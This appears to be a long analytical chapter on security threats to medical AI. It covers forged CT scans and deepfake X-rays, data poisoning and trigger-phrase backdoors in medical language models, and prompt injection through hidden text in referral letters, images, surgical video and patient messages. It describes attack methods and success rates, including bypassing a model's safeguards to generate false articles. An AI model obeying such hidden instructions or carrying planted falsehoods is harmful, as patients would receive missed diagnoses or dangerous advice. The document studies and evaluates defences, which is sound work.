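The readers did well on the authentic scans in the first part, clearing every healthy patient and finding the cancer in 29 of 30 readings of sick ones. They thought a third of the inserted cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy and all of them needed some follow-up. Only one reader mentioned anything odd, some noise where a cancer had been.

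The AI had won a million-dollar competition for diagnosing lung cancer in 2017. According to the paper, the attack fooled it completely, but the detailed results for the first part show that the AI still found cancer in 4 of the 30 patients whose cancer the researchers had tried to remove. The radiologists' error rate on removals was 90% in those results, not 94%, so the AI did slightly better than the doctors at finding what the attack had left behind.

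The figures for warned readers are much less reliable because they come from only three readers and five scans of each kind, so 60% is nine of 15 readings and 87% is 13. The warning seemed to help with added cancers, and one radiologist noticed a pattern that revealed several of them. It helped less with removed cancers, probably because nothing suspicious is left to examine. Warned readers also mistook genuine scans for altered ones and had little confidence in their answers.

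The researchers also tried a cruder forgery, using software to paste real tumours from other scans into ten healthy ones without adapting them to the surrounding tissue. One of the radiologists identified all ten as fakes, but also rejected three of ten authentic scans. An attacker therefore has to do better than cut and paste to fool a human reader, at least one who is looking for forgeries.

Three radiologists is a small sample. Mirsky and colleagues argue that their readers agreed so closely that adding more would probably not change the result, but this shows only that these three were alike. The experiment also didn't test what would happen after the scans were read. A biopsy of an inserted tumour would find no cancer, and a repeat scan would show a clean lung unless the attacker altered that too. But a patient whose cancer was removed from the scan may go home without further tests.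 Removal is therefore probably the more dangerous attack, and the warning did less to protect against it.

### Reaching the scans in a hospital

For the hospital experiment, the researchers needed brief physical access to the CT scanner room. They entered at night when cleaners had opened the doors, and took 30 seconds to connect a small computer to the cable between the scanner's workstation and the PACS network. They could then control that computer wirelessly from the waiting room, about 20 metres away.

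The researchers scanned a medical dummy and watched where the images went. The scanner's workstation sent one copy, unencrypted, to an internal service for viewing scans in a web browser. A second copy went to the PACS using TLS, the standard protocol for encrypting network traffic, but to their surprise, the researchers could read its contents too. Within ten minutes, they had also collected the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members from other unencrypted traffic.

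The hospital's PACS supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations worldwide, told the researchers that its customers did not encrypt this traffic because doing so "is not common practice". Some old scanners and databases could not handle encryption, and some hospitals assumed that a network without a direct internet connection did not need it.

Other attackers might not have to enter the building. *Medicine in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review of security in healthcare, says DICOM was designed for closed, trusted hospital networks. It cites a 2017 search of the internet by investigators at Massachusetts General Hospital, who found 2,782 unsecured DICOM servers, 750 of which let outsiders query patient information. These counts are old, and a server that answers queries does not necessarily let outsiders replace its images, but the counts suggest that access was often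 easier than hospitals believed.

The CT-GAN experiments are good evidence for the first premise of the argument against reliance and for the part of the second about access and skill. But the altered scans that fooled the radiologists did not travel through the hospital network, so nobody demonstrated the whole attack from scanner to diagnosis. The evidence on motive is hypothetical. Mirsky and colleagues imagine someone giving a political candidate a false cancer diagnosis, or a claimant adding a spinal fracture to his own scan. The scenario closest to existing crime is a variant of ransomware in which the attacker alters a few scans and demands money to reveal which ones. The hospital would then have reason to doubt every image in its archive, whether a doctor or an AI reads it.

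### Invented X-rays

By 2026, faking an X-ray no longer required training a network. Mickael Tordjman of the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York and his colleagues used ChatGPT to make some of the fakes for a study published in *Radiology* in March. In the study, 17 radiologists from six countries examined 264 X-rays, half of them synthetic, according to *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from RSNA, the society that owns the journal. The study used two sets of images, according to its abstract, which appears in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*. One set had 154 X-rays of various parts of the body, including 77 fakes made by GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that ChatGPT then used to make images. The other had 110 chest X-rays, 55 of them made by RoentGen, a chest X-ray generator built by Stanford researchers.

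The radiologists diagnosed the images in the first set and rated their quality without knowing the study's purpose. When the researchers then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, seven of the 17 radiologists (41%) said that some images came from AI. After being warned about the synthetic images, the radiologists distinguished them from real ones with an average accuracy of 75% on the GPT-4o set and 70% on the RoentGen set, where guessing would give 50%. Individual scores on the GPT-4o set ranged from 58% to 92%. Accuracy did not improve with experience, but specialists in bones and joints did better than the others.

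Four multimodal models, which accept both images and text, were tested on the same task. On the GPT-4o images, GPT-4o was right 85% of the time and its successor GPT-5 83%, compared with 59% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and 56% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two best models beat the average radiologist, but both came from OpenAI, whose software had made the fakes. On the RoentGen images, the four models' accuracy ranged from 52% to 89%. These models are all from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how current ones would perform.

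Tordjman says that fake scans often look too perfect, with bones that are too smooth, spines that are too straight, lungs that are too symmetrical and fractures that are unusually clean. Doctors could learn to look for these signs, but better image generators may not produce them.

An invented X-ray like these is most useful for deceiving someone who has never seen the patient's real images, such as an insurer who receives a picture of a broken wrist from a claimant. To harm a hospital patient with one, an attacker would have to put it into the archive under that patient's name, and it would have to match the patient's earlier X-rays. A different rib cage or a missing pacemaker could expose it. Altering the patient's own scan avoids this problem, since everything outside the altered area is genuine.

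In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches using newer image generators from OpenAI and Google. For half of the fakes, the generator received only a written description of the disease. For the other half, it also received a normal X-ray from a person of the same sex and similar age, and added the disease to it. Four radiologists looked at 1,280 fakes and 320 real X-rays one at a time. They recognised 56.1% of the fakes made from text alone but only 34.0% of those based on a real X-ray, probably because the latter kept more of the real anatomy, contrast and grain.

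Even this differs somewhat from altering a hospital patient's scan, since the readers had no earlier X-rays of the same person for comparison. When the researchers placed each missed fake beside a real X-ray of the same disease, the radiologists, who knew that exactly one of the two was fake, identified it in 79% of cases for the OpenAI model and 84% for Google's.

### Would relying less on AI help?

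In CT-GAN's first trial, radiologists accepted 99% of the added cancers, so replacing the AI with a radiologist would have prevented about one error in a hundred. For removed cancers, the detailed results suggest that it would have prevented none. *H*, the harm that less reliance would prevent, is therefore close to zero here, so the evidence that makes the first premise look strong contributes little to the fourth. Bhayana and Krishna took a similar view in an editorial published with the *Radiology* study. AuntMinnie's *Can you spot a ‘deepfake’ x-ray?* reports that they described the study as a call to improve imaging systems, not an indictment of AI.

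There are two serious objections to this reply. The first is that AI gives attackers more ways in. Someone who takes over the server of a platform such as PACS-AI may gain access to many patients' images. This is a real drawback, but hospitals already connect the PACS to doctors' computers, remote workstations and the machines that handle appointments. In the hospital that Mirsky and colleagues tested, one of the unencrypted copies was going to a web viewer unrelated to AI.

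The risk an AI server adds depends on its permissions. Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets only the permissions its task requires. An AI server needs to read images and add a report, but not to overwrite the originals. If it cannot overwrite them, an intruder on the server can falsify the AI's result but not the scan that the radiologist opens, and a careful radiologist may notice that the two disagree. An AI server with full control of the archive would be much more worrying.

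The other objection is that if software alone decides that a scan is normal, a forgery needs to fool only the software. The CT-GAN results suggest that a radiologist who only reads the same file adds little protection against a good forgery. But a doctor can also catch a crude one, compare the scan with last year's, or ask why a patient who is coughing blood has clear lungs. Software that reads scans unsupervised may do none of this, and it would also be vulnerable to invisible noise. The objection is a sound reason to restrict unsupervised AI, but not to give up AI that works alongside a radiologist.

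### Encryption, signatures and watermarks

Asking people to look harder will not solve the problem. In the chest X-ray study by Wang and colleagues, radiologists wrongly called 7.6% of the real images synthetic. If a hospital took 10,000 X-rays and somebody altered ten of them, a radiologist performing at the study's rates would flag about three of the ten, along with roughly 760 genuine ones. Real rates would differ, because 80% of the study's images were fake and the radiologists knew to look for fakes. Still, a hospital could not investigate anywhere near that many alarms.

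Encryption in transit prevents someone with a device on the cable from reading a scan or replacing it undetected, provided the machines also verify each other's identity. This would have stopped the attack at the hospital, but it does not protect images already stored in the PACS or on a computer the attacker controls. *Medicine in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* says internal DICOM traffic is still often unencrypted, for the same reasons Mirsky and colleagues heard in 2019.

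A digital signature stays with the image after it arrives. It builds on the hash that Finlayson and colleagues wanted cameras to store. If the hash is stored unprotected with the image, an intruder can alter the image and calculate a new hash to match. The scanner therefore encrypts the hash with a private key to make the signature. Any viewer with the matching public key can recover the hash, calculate a new one from the image and compare the two. An intruder without the private key cannot make a valid signature for an altered image.

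DICOM's *Security and System Management Profiles* (2024) defines a signature that a device can add to the images it creates, so that others can verify that nobody has altered the pixel data since. Devices that support the feature may sign every image but do not have to. The 2026 edition also describes signatures by a named technician or doctor, whom the system identifies by a login or smart card. The 2022 edition includes rules that require receiving systems to protect stored images against tampering and check signatures wherever possible, but these apply only to products that claim to follow them.

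Including signatures in the standard has not been enough to get them widely used. In 2019, Mirsky and colleagues knew of PACS suppliers that offered signatures but had never seen a hospital system using them. Seven years later, Tordjman's team was still recommending that scanners attach signatures automatically at capture, which suggests that the practice had not become routine.

A valid signature shows only that the image has not changed since a particular key signed it. If malware on the scanner's workstation inserts a tumour before signing, the forged scan still gets a valid signature. Signatures would not stop a fraudster who sends a friend with a broken arm to be scanned in his place, because the friend's X-ray is genuine and would be validly signed. They also don't show whether the doctor or the AI has read the image correctly.

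Watermarking hides a signal in an image's pixels. Tampering damages the signal, which can reveal where someone changed the image. But watermarking also adds noise to an image that a doctor needs to examine for faint abnormalities, and Mirsky and colleagues found no medical products that used it. They also tried a forensic method for finding breaks in a camera's characteristic noise. It did not work on their altered scans without adaptation, because the calculations that turn X-ray measurements into a CT image change the noise.

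Signatures are the most promising of these defences against tampering after capture, and they suit AI well because software can check every scan before analysing it and refuse any that fails, without becoming less accurate on the rest. Scans with no signature are harder to handle, and at first they would include most of the archive and many images from other hospitals. Refusing them all would make the software of little use for years, but accepting them would let an attacker alter a scan and delete its signature. A hospital could reduce this problem by requiring signatures only from its own newer scanners and treating any unsigned image from them as suspicious.

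## Medical misinformation planted in training data

Signing a scan protects the image but not the model that analyses it. A model trained on tampered data may give a false answer even when the scan is authentic or the question is honest. Language models are especially exposed because developers train them on huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured how little false text it takes to make such a model produce harmful medical claims more often.

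### Poisoning The Pile

The researchers, most of them at New York University, worked with The Pile, a popular collection of text for training language models. They chose 60 medical topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. TechSpot reports that The Pile contained more than 14 million references to these topics.

Most of The Pile's medical text comes from PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's collection of research papers, which outsiders cannot easily alter. But a significant share comes from Common Crawl, a collection of raw web pages of unverified origin. Alber and colleagues classed Common Crawl as vulnerable to planted misinformation, along with sources such as GitHub and YouTube subtitles. They classed Wikipedia as stable, though they noted that a false edit made just before a crawler copied the page could still get through.

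The researchers easily got round the safeguards of GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, and had it write the false articles in the style of research papers. It produced 50,000 for each field, or 5,000 for each topic under attack. NYU Langone, the university's hospital system, gives the example of an invented study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. It adds that an attacker could hide such articles in a web page's invisible code, where a crawler might still collect them.

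The researchers inserted the false articles themselves rather than waiting for a crawler to collect them. They changed the software that feeds text to a model during training so that it sometimes substituted passages from these articles. In the first experiments, they trained seven models with 1.3 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. One was trained without the false articles. For the other six, false articles about one of the fields made up 0.5% or 1% of the training text. According to TechSpot, the poisoned models produced more misinformation about the attacked topics and more harmful content about other medical subjects.

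### One million tokens in 100 billion

Few attackers could plant half a percent of a model's training text, so the researchers looked for the smallest amount that would work. They trained larger models, with 4 billion parameters, on about 100 billion tokens, which are the words and fragments of words into which a model divides text. The misinformation in this experiment was about vaccines. The smallest share with a statistically significant effect was 0.001%:

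100,000,000,000 × 0.00001 = 1,000,000 tokens

In *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, Tangermann quotes the paper's finding that 2,000 articles, which cost five dollars to generate, led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content.

To measure harm, the researchers gave the models the start of a sentence, such as "side effects of" and the name of a vaccine, and let them continue. The researchers read hundreds of passages from clean and poisoned models and judged which were potentially harmful. The 4.8% is almost certainly a difference in percentage points, or about one extra harmful passage in 21. A relative increase of 4.8%, for instance from 7.0% to 7.3% of passages, would be too small to detect without reading tens of thousands of them.

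The evidence for the 0.001% figure is not strong. Carew, who summarised the study for doctors, gives a P value of 0.038, which means that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time. The researchers had also tried larger shares of false text first, and they used only one training collection. Six of the ten sentence openings about vaccines concerned safety, risks or side effects, so the rate of harm might be lower for ordinary questions. It is reasonable to conclude that a very small share of false text can do damage, but not that 0.001% is the threshold.

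The five dollars paid only for writing the articles. An attacker would also have to get them onto pages that a crawler copies and past any filters the developer uses. TechSpot quotes the researchers' estimate that a similar attack on Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than 100 dollars. The estimate assumes that 0.001% would still be enough in a model more than 17 times the size, which the experiment did not test.

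### Why medical exams missed the damage

The poisoned models scored about as well as the clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks. One of these, MedQA, has 1,273 test questions taken from professional medical exams. For each question, the researchers count the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its choice, so the model doesn't write an answer. A model can choose correctly from a short list and still write something false when completing a sentence on its own.

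The questions are also spread over all of medicine. If 13 of the 1,273 concerned the topic under attack, and poisoning made the model get half of those wrong, its score would fall by about half a percentage point. The standard error for a test of this size is more than one point, so nobody would notice the drop. A better test would ask for written answers on topics an attacker might target, but clinicians would have to read the answers, which is slow and expensive.

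The researchers tried three ordinary remedies, and none significantly reduced the harm. They instructed the model to follow the best medical evidence, gave it relevant PubMed abstracts, and trained a poisoned model further on 16,407 medical questions and answers. But these models had not been trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, so instructing them was a poor test of whether the same remedy would work on a commercial product.

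### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues had more success with a check on the model's output. It uses a knowledge graph, a database of medical concepts and the relationships between them, such as which diseases a drug may treat. Theirs contained 21,706 concepts and 416,302 relationships, which an algorithm had extracted from PubMed. The check has four steps.

1. GPT-4 reads the answer and breaks its medical claims into triplets, each made up of two concepts and a relationship. For example, one triplet might be *aspirin, does not treat, haemorrhagic stroke*.
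2. A smaller model converts each part into numbers that represent its meaning and finds the closest entries in the graph. This allows "lung cancer" to match "lung carcinoma".
3. The software looks for the matching triplet in the graph. If the claim is negative, it reverses the result. The graph does not list aspirin as a treatment for haemorrhagic stroke, so the claim that aspirin does not treat it passes.
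4. If the graph does not support a claim, the software flags it as potentially harmful.

The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages. NYU Langone says it works in near real time and could provide "robust protection". But the detailed results also show that 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful and that its overall accuracy was 78.1%. Together, the three figures imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the check also flagged about 56% of the harmless ones.

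False alarms would be a serious problem in a clinic, where most answers are presumably harmless. If 50 of every 1,000 answers were harmful, the check would catch about 46 of them but also raise about 536 false alarms, and doctors would soon learn to ignore it.

The check could also pass advice to take ten times the normal dose of the right drug, because the graph lists relationships, not doses or the circumstances of a particular patient. If a new treatment is missing from the graph, the software will flag correct advice about it. For negative claims, the software reverses the result. If the graph omits an interaction between two drugs, the false claim that they do not interact will therefore pass, and such false reassurance could be very dangerous.

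Tangermann quotes the researchers' conclusion that language models "should not be used for diagnostic or therapeutic tasks before better safeguards are developed". This is an argument against relying on the models until safeguards improve, and poisoning supports it better than forged scans do, because a doctor can avoid a model's false claim about a vaccine by using a good reference book, while a radiologist working without AI will still see a forged tumour. But the experiment did not measure how often doctors would act on such claims, or what patients would lose if doctors stopped using the models. Carew is more moderate about his own practice, where he would keep using medical AI tools to supplement traditional references while remaining critical of the tools' answers.

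### What 250 documents can do

Alber and colleagues' estimate for Llama 2 assumes that the number of false articles an attacker needs grows in proportion to the size of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption for backdoors. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models more text, as developers normally do. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text.

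With 250 documents, the attack worked at every size. With 100, it did not work. A poisoned document contained 1,680 tokens on average, so for the largest model the calculation is

250 × 1,680 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

or about a sixth of the share in the vaccine experiment. The largest model had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not dilute the attack. Adding more clean data to a training collection may therefore give less protection than developers had assumed.

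The backdoor was crude. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. After training, the models wrote gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behaved normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it without further training. In other experiments, they made a model switch from English to German, and they fine-tuned two chatbots (trained the finished models further on a smaller set of examples) to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Here too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share, even when the amount of clean data increased a hundredfold.

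Using 250 documents to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase doesn't show that the same number can change its medical advice. A doctor who received a page of gibberish would ignore it. More importantly, no clean document contains the trigger, so nothing else in the training data teaches the model a different response to it, whereas accurate documents about a vaccine contradict a false claim that it is dangerous. This probably makes a false belief harder to plant than a response to a meaningless phrase, although nobody has directly compared the two.

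An attacker might try using a drug's name as the trigger, since doctors would type it themselves. But the name also appears in many legitimate documents, so the attacker would lose much of the advantage of a trigger. A rare phrase would keep that advantage, but the attacker would have to get it into the doctor's question or the patient's record.

Souly and colleagues say they did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the safety training that commercial models go through, or whether planting more complicated behaviour takes more poisoned documents. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Their largest model was small by current standards.

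Defences against backdoors have had partial success in medical models. *SCOUT* (2025) tested a defence on seven small language models fine-tuned as medical chatbots, the largest with about a billion parameters. Depending on the model, the backdoor worked in 31% to 100% of attempts without the defence and 0% to 52% with it.

### Eight attacks that have not happened

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) draws on 41 studies published between 2019 and 2025 to construct eight hypothetical attacks on hospital AI. In one, someone with access to a hospital's imaging archive (PACS) adds 250 to 300 poisoned images to a collection of a million, and a pneumonia detector learns to miss the disease in certain groups of patients. In another, an attacker pays 200 to 500 people to visit clinics over 12 to 18 months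 and describe scripted symptoms. AI note-taking software records the visits, and the hospital later trains its other models on the notes.

The paper's summary says that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise healthcare AI, usually with at least 60% success, and that detection commonly takes 6 to 12 months. The evidence for these two claims differs greatly.

Many of the experiments behind the sample counts were not medical. The results for image models come largely from standard collections of everyday pictures, with only some medical images. One row of the summary table covers language models of 0.6 to 13 billion parameters, the range Souly and colleagues tested, but it cites a 2023 paper by Wan and colleagues. Souly and colleagues describe that paper as an attack on T5, an older kind of language model. The numbers may still be about right, but they show what is possible in a laboratory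 with a suitable trigger, not that 250 images would teach a hospital's scanner software to miss pneumonia in one ethnic group.

Nobody has measured the time to detection. Abtahi and colleagues say their figures are estimates based on expert judgement, not empirical findings. However, a later summary in their paper lists 6 to 12 months under what "empirical findings demonstrate", and other passages give 6 to 24 months or longer. Abtahi and colleagues rate their confidence as medium for five of the scenarios and low for three, including the one with the paid patients. The paper provides no evidence for *a*, the number of serious attempts in a year, because it does not record any attacks on hospitals.

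Its account of hospital access is more useful. Radiology technicians, laboratory staff and data analysts add to training data as part of their jobs, so any of them who wanted to corrupt it would not need to break in. Finding an attack may require comparing the records of many patients, which privacy law can make harder. Abtahi and colleagues describe this as a practical difficulty rather than an absolute legal barrier.

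According to the paper, patient safety "may require" a move towards more interpretable models, and the medical community must consider whether opaque models, whose reasoning people cannot inspect, are appropriate for life-or-death decisions. The paper does not call for a ban on opaque models in such decisions. Its main example is Dynasmile, orthodontic software that reduces a video of a patient's smile to 13 points on the face and eight measurements. If poisoning made the software place a point somewhere anatomically impossible, a simple rule would catch the error.

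This design is good where possible, but an attacker could aim for errors that stay within the rules, such as a measurement that is wrong by two millimetres but still anatomically plausible. An interpretable model can also learn a false pattern from poisoned data, although a person inspecting the model has a better chance of finding it.

### Tampering with a finished model

Han and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, tampered with a model directly instead of poisoning its training data. They inserted chosen medical falsehoods by altering just 1.1% of the model's parameters, and confirmed the method on 1,025 such falsehoods. The model still performed well on other biomedical tasks, so this attack, too, would be hard to detect with general tests.

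Attackers can also plant misinformation by fine-tuning a model. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several models on summaries of 1,000 real hospital notes, paired with either correct or harmful answers about whether the patient should have a Covid-19 vaccine, which drugs to prescribe and which tests to order. The harmful answers included convincing medical reasons. They then tested the models on summaries of another 200 notes. The table gives the share of test patients for whom two of the models made each recommendation.

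| Recommendation | GPT-4o, clean | GPT-4o, poisoned | Llama 3.3 70B, clean | Llama 3.3 70B, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 vaccine | 99.5% | 20.4% | 100% | 12.9% |
| Dangerous drug combination | 0.5% | 60.2% | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| MRI scan | 45.5% | 97.0% | 46.8% | 98.0% |
| CT scan | 75.0% | 92.0% | 73.6% | 97.0% |

These effects are far larger than the 4.8 points in the vaccine experiment, but the attackers also had far more control. Yang and colleagues found that the effect grew with the share of poisoned examples, and that for CT scans and X-rays it levelled off only when around 75% of the training set was poisoned. With 1,000 training notes, that is about 750 examples, more than the 100 to 500 in Abtahi and colleagues' summary. Competition between clean and poisoned examples could explain the difference, because this attack had no special trigger and every clean example trained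 the model against the poisoned behaviour.

The vaccine attack lowered GPT-4o's score on one exam from 73.6% to 69.9%, a difference of nearly four standard errors, so Yang and colleagues are not quite right to say that the poisoned and clean versions performed at the same level on medical benchmarks. But a hospital that had only the poisoned version would see a score of about 70% and have no obvious reason to suspect the model.

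### Who could carry out these attacks

| Attack | What the attacker must reach | Who could plausibly do it |
|---|---|---|
| False articles on the web | Pages that a crawler copies | Almost anyone, including campaigners and companies with a product to sell |
| Backdoor with a rare trigger | The training text, and later the model's input | Someone who can also get the trigger into a question or record |
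| False records in a hospital's training data | The collection of images or notes | An insider, such as a technician or data analyst |
| Altered weights | The model file | A developer's employee, an intruder, or someone who shares altered copies |
| Malicious fine-tuning | The model and a way to distribute it | The same people, and firms that adapt models for hospitals |

Publishing false articles is the easiest of these attacks, but it gives the attacker the least control. The attacker cannot be sure which developers will use the text, and the effects may take months or years to appear. This would suit somebody who wants to discredit vaccines in general, but not somebody who wants to harm a particular patient. Much of the false text already on the web was not put there to attack AI, and TechSpot reports that the researchers also worry about this incidental poisoning.

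Malicious fine-tuning offers a clearer profit. A drug company could make a model favour its product, or a clinic could make one recommend extra scans. Yang and colleagues name both kinds of organisation as possible attackers. The attack is not technically demanding, since Yang and colleagues fine-tuned one of the smaller models on a single rented graphics card. Getting a hospital to install the altered model is harder. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* notes that researchers commonly share trained models and clinical researchers often build on them, so a useful free model might spread without much scrutiny.

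### Provenance, comparison and monitoring

The main defence against false web text is data provenance, a record of where each document came from and what has happened to it since. A developer could use it to take medical text mainly from PubMed and leave out anonymous web pages, or to find and remove a source that turns out to be false. This would make the five-dollar attack much harder, but some of the remaining text could still be wrong, since PubMed also contains outdated treatment advice. A hospital can ask its supplier for this record but usually cannot create one itself.

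The developer of a finished model can sign its file, as a scanner can sign an image, and the hospital can check the signature before installing the model. This is cheap and stops an intruder or a stranger from passing off a copy with altered weights as the original. It does not protect the hospital if the developer signs a model without knowing that its training data was poisoned, or if a dishonest firm signs its own malicious version.

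Comparing a model with a clean version can help reveal poisoning. Yang and colleagues found that the weights added during fine-tuning tended to be larger in poisoned models, but it is hard to say what counts as large without a clean version. They also found that rewording the questions made the fine-tuning attack on GPT-4o considerably less successful, which suggests that a hospital could look for answers that change with the wording. But most of this benefit disappeared when the attackers included reworded questions in the poisoned training set.

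Abtahi and colleagues propose running several different models and investigating patterns in their disagreements, but acknowledge that nobody has validated this in a clinic. They argue that different models are unlikely to share the same weakness. That may be true of weaknesses that come from a hospital's own data, but models from different companies often learn from the same web pages, and Souly and colleagues' results suggest that the same few hundred documents could affect models of very different sizes. Models also disagree a great deal without being attacked. GPT-4 initially recommended the vaccine for all of Yang and colleagues' test patients, while Llama 2 70B recommended it for only 8%.

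Monitoring outcomes can reveal an attack even if no one knows how it works. If a model began recommending a dangerous drug combination for 60% of patients, a pharmacist would notice quickly. A narrower attack would be harder to detect. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 pneumonia cases a month and its software normally misses 5% of them, or 50. An attack that raised the miss rate to 20% in a group with 40 cases would add only six missed cases, less than the normal monthly variation of about seven. Within the group, missed cases would rise from two to eight, which chance would rarely explain. The hospital would find the problem only if it counted errors separately for that group and learned from later tests which patients really had pneumonia.

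## Hidden instructions and false documents given to medical language models

Giving a misleading document to a trained model works immediately and requires no access to the model itself, whereas false articles planted on the web may sit for years before a model learns from them, if one ever does. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that for tools that look up documents or act as agents, instructions hidden in those documents are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data.

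### How a referral letter can give orders

Suppose a GP refers a patient with rectal bleeding to a hospital that uses a language model to summarise incoming letters and suggest how urgent each one is. Somebody has added a sentence to the letter, in white type on a white background, telling any software that reads it to describe the case as routine. A doctor who opens the letter can't see the sentence, but the program that extracts the text ignores its colour, so the model receives it.

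The hospital's instructions and the letter reach the model as one long sequence of tokens. The model then writes its summary one token at a time, and the probability of a particular summary *y* is

P(*y* | *s*, *d*) = ∏ₜ P(*y*ₜ | *s*, *d*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

where *s* is the hospital's instructions, *d* is the letter and *y*ₜ is the token at position *t*. Nothing in this formula makes *s* a command and *d* mere material. Both simply change the probability of the next token. Developers put markers around each part and train models to give more weight to the operator's text, but this produces a tendency, not a rule that the software enforces. Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers can avoid by sending commands and data separately. A standard language model has no separate channel for commands.

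Medical documents make the problem harder because they are full of legitimate instructions. The same letter might contain a request for the hospital to repeat a blood test in two weeks, and a good summary has to include that. The model therefore cannot ignore every request, and has to work out whom each one is addressed to and whether the writer was entitled to make it.

The hidden sentence has no effect on a doctor who reads the letter, so not using the software would prevent all of the harm. In this respect, prompt injection is a much stronger reason not to rely on AI than forged scans are.

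### Instructions written on cancer images

The July 2024 preprint *Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models in Oncology*, by Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, was an early test of prompt injection in medicine and used liver scans from nine patients. The published version, *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025), used 18 images, each showing a confirmed cancer that a specialist would find highly suspicious. The set had three each of liver CT scans, liver MRI scans, liver ultrasound scans, melanoma photographs, endoscopy pictures and microscope slides.

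The researchers asked four general-purpose models to describe each image. In the attacks, they added an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy, placing it in the typed request, the image itself or a previous image in the same conversation. The lettering in the images was either large and clear, tiny, or almost the same shade as the background. A doctor scored the answers. An attack did not count as successful if the answer mentioned that the model was ignoring the disease as instructed, since that would alert the reader.

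| Model | Cancers missed, no attack | Cancers missed, attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Faint or tiny lettering worked about as well as easily readable lettering against GPT-4o and Reka Core, but faint lettering was much less effective against the two Claude models. Claude 3 Opus missed only 14% of cancers when the lettering was faint, a lower rate than without any attack, so it probably could not read the instruction.

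These models were poor at finding cancer even when nobody attacked them. Reka Core missed 41% of obvious tumours, which would have given a hospital good reason not to let it read scans. All 18 images contained a cancer, so the experiment could not show whether the attack can also make a model report cancer where there is none.

Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, laid false text over video clips of operations. All four models they tested missed real bleeding more often when the text stated that there was none. When the text stated that there was bleeding, the accuracy of one model, Qwen 2.5-VL, fell from 70% to 3% on clips without bleeding. The study used only ten clips with bleeding and ten without, and a surgeon can normally see whether the patient is bleeding.

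Their larger test used 100 clips and eight tasks, such as spotting a needle or a polyp. Misleading text shown throughout the clip reduced the accuracy of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from 74% to 22% and that of the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro from 80% to 50%. The newer model sometimes warned that the text did not match the video. This is progress, but a model that is wrong half the time under attack is still not safe to rely on.

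### Tampering with a patient's messages

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, December 2025) tested medical advice given over a whole conversation. In each of 12 scenarios, a simulated patient describes a complaint, asks for treatment, receives a recommendation, asks whether it is safe and then gets follow-up advice. In the attacked conversations, software added hidden instructions to the patient's request for treatment. Some instructions promoted a product in terms that suited the patient's condition. Others, used for most of the more dangerous drugs, cited invented research or guidelines.

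The researchers ran each scenario three times on each of three lighter, cheaper models, which gave 108 attacked conversations, and ran another 108 without an attack as controls. The attack succeeded in 102 of the 108 conversations (94.4%), whereas the models made the unsafe recommendation in only four of the controls. It succeeded every time against GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and in 30 of 36 conversations with Claude 3 Haiku.

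The overall success rate combines very different kinds of harm. In five of the 12 scenarios, the attacker only wanted the model to recommend red ginseng, and these account for 45 of the 102 successes. In another, the attacker wanted it to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy. Claude 3 Haiku refused in all three attempts, while the other two models recommended the drug in all six of theirs. The paper reports 33 successes in 36 conversations for the most dangerous scenarios, but it lists five of these scenarios, which would make 45 conversations. Its figures for the top two levels of harm appear to have been swapped, so the correct result is probably 42 out of 45.

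In 75 of the 108 attacked conversations (69.4%), the bad advice persisted in the follow-up, after the patient had asked about safety. Claude 3 Haiku was much more likely than the other models to drop it. For opioids, the manipulated advice persisted in 18 of 36 conversations, but 10 of the 36 control conversations also contained mildly inappropriate opioid advice at that point, so the attack does not explain all of it.

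In October 2025, Lee and colleagues ran a small extra test on three flagship models, using only the thalidomide scenario and a refined attack that altered the patient's first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended the drug in all five attempts, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four of five. None of the models recommended it without the attack. The test shows that the attack was possible, but five successes in five attempts are compatible with a true rate as low as 48% (95% confidence interval).

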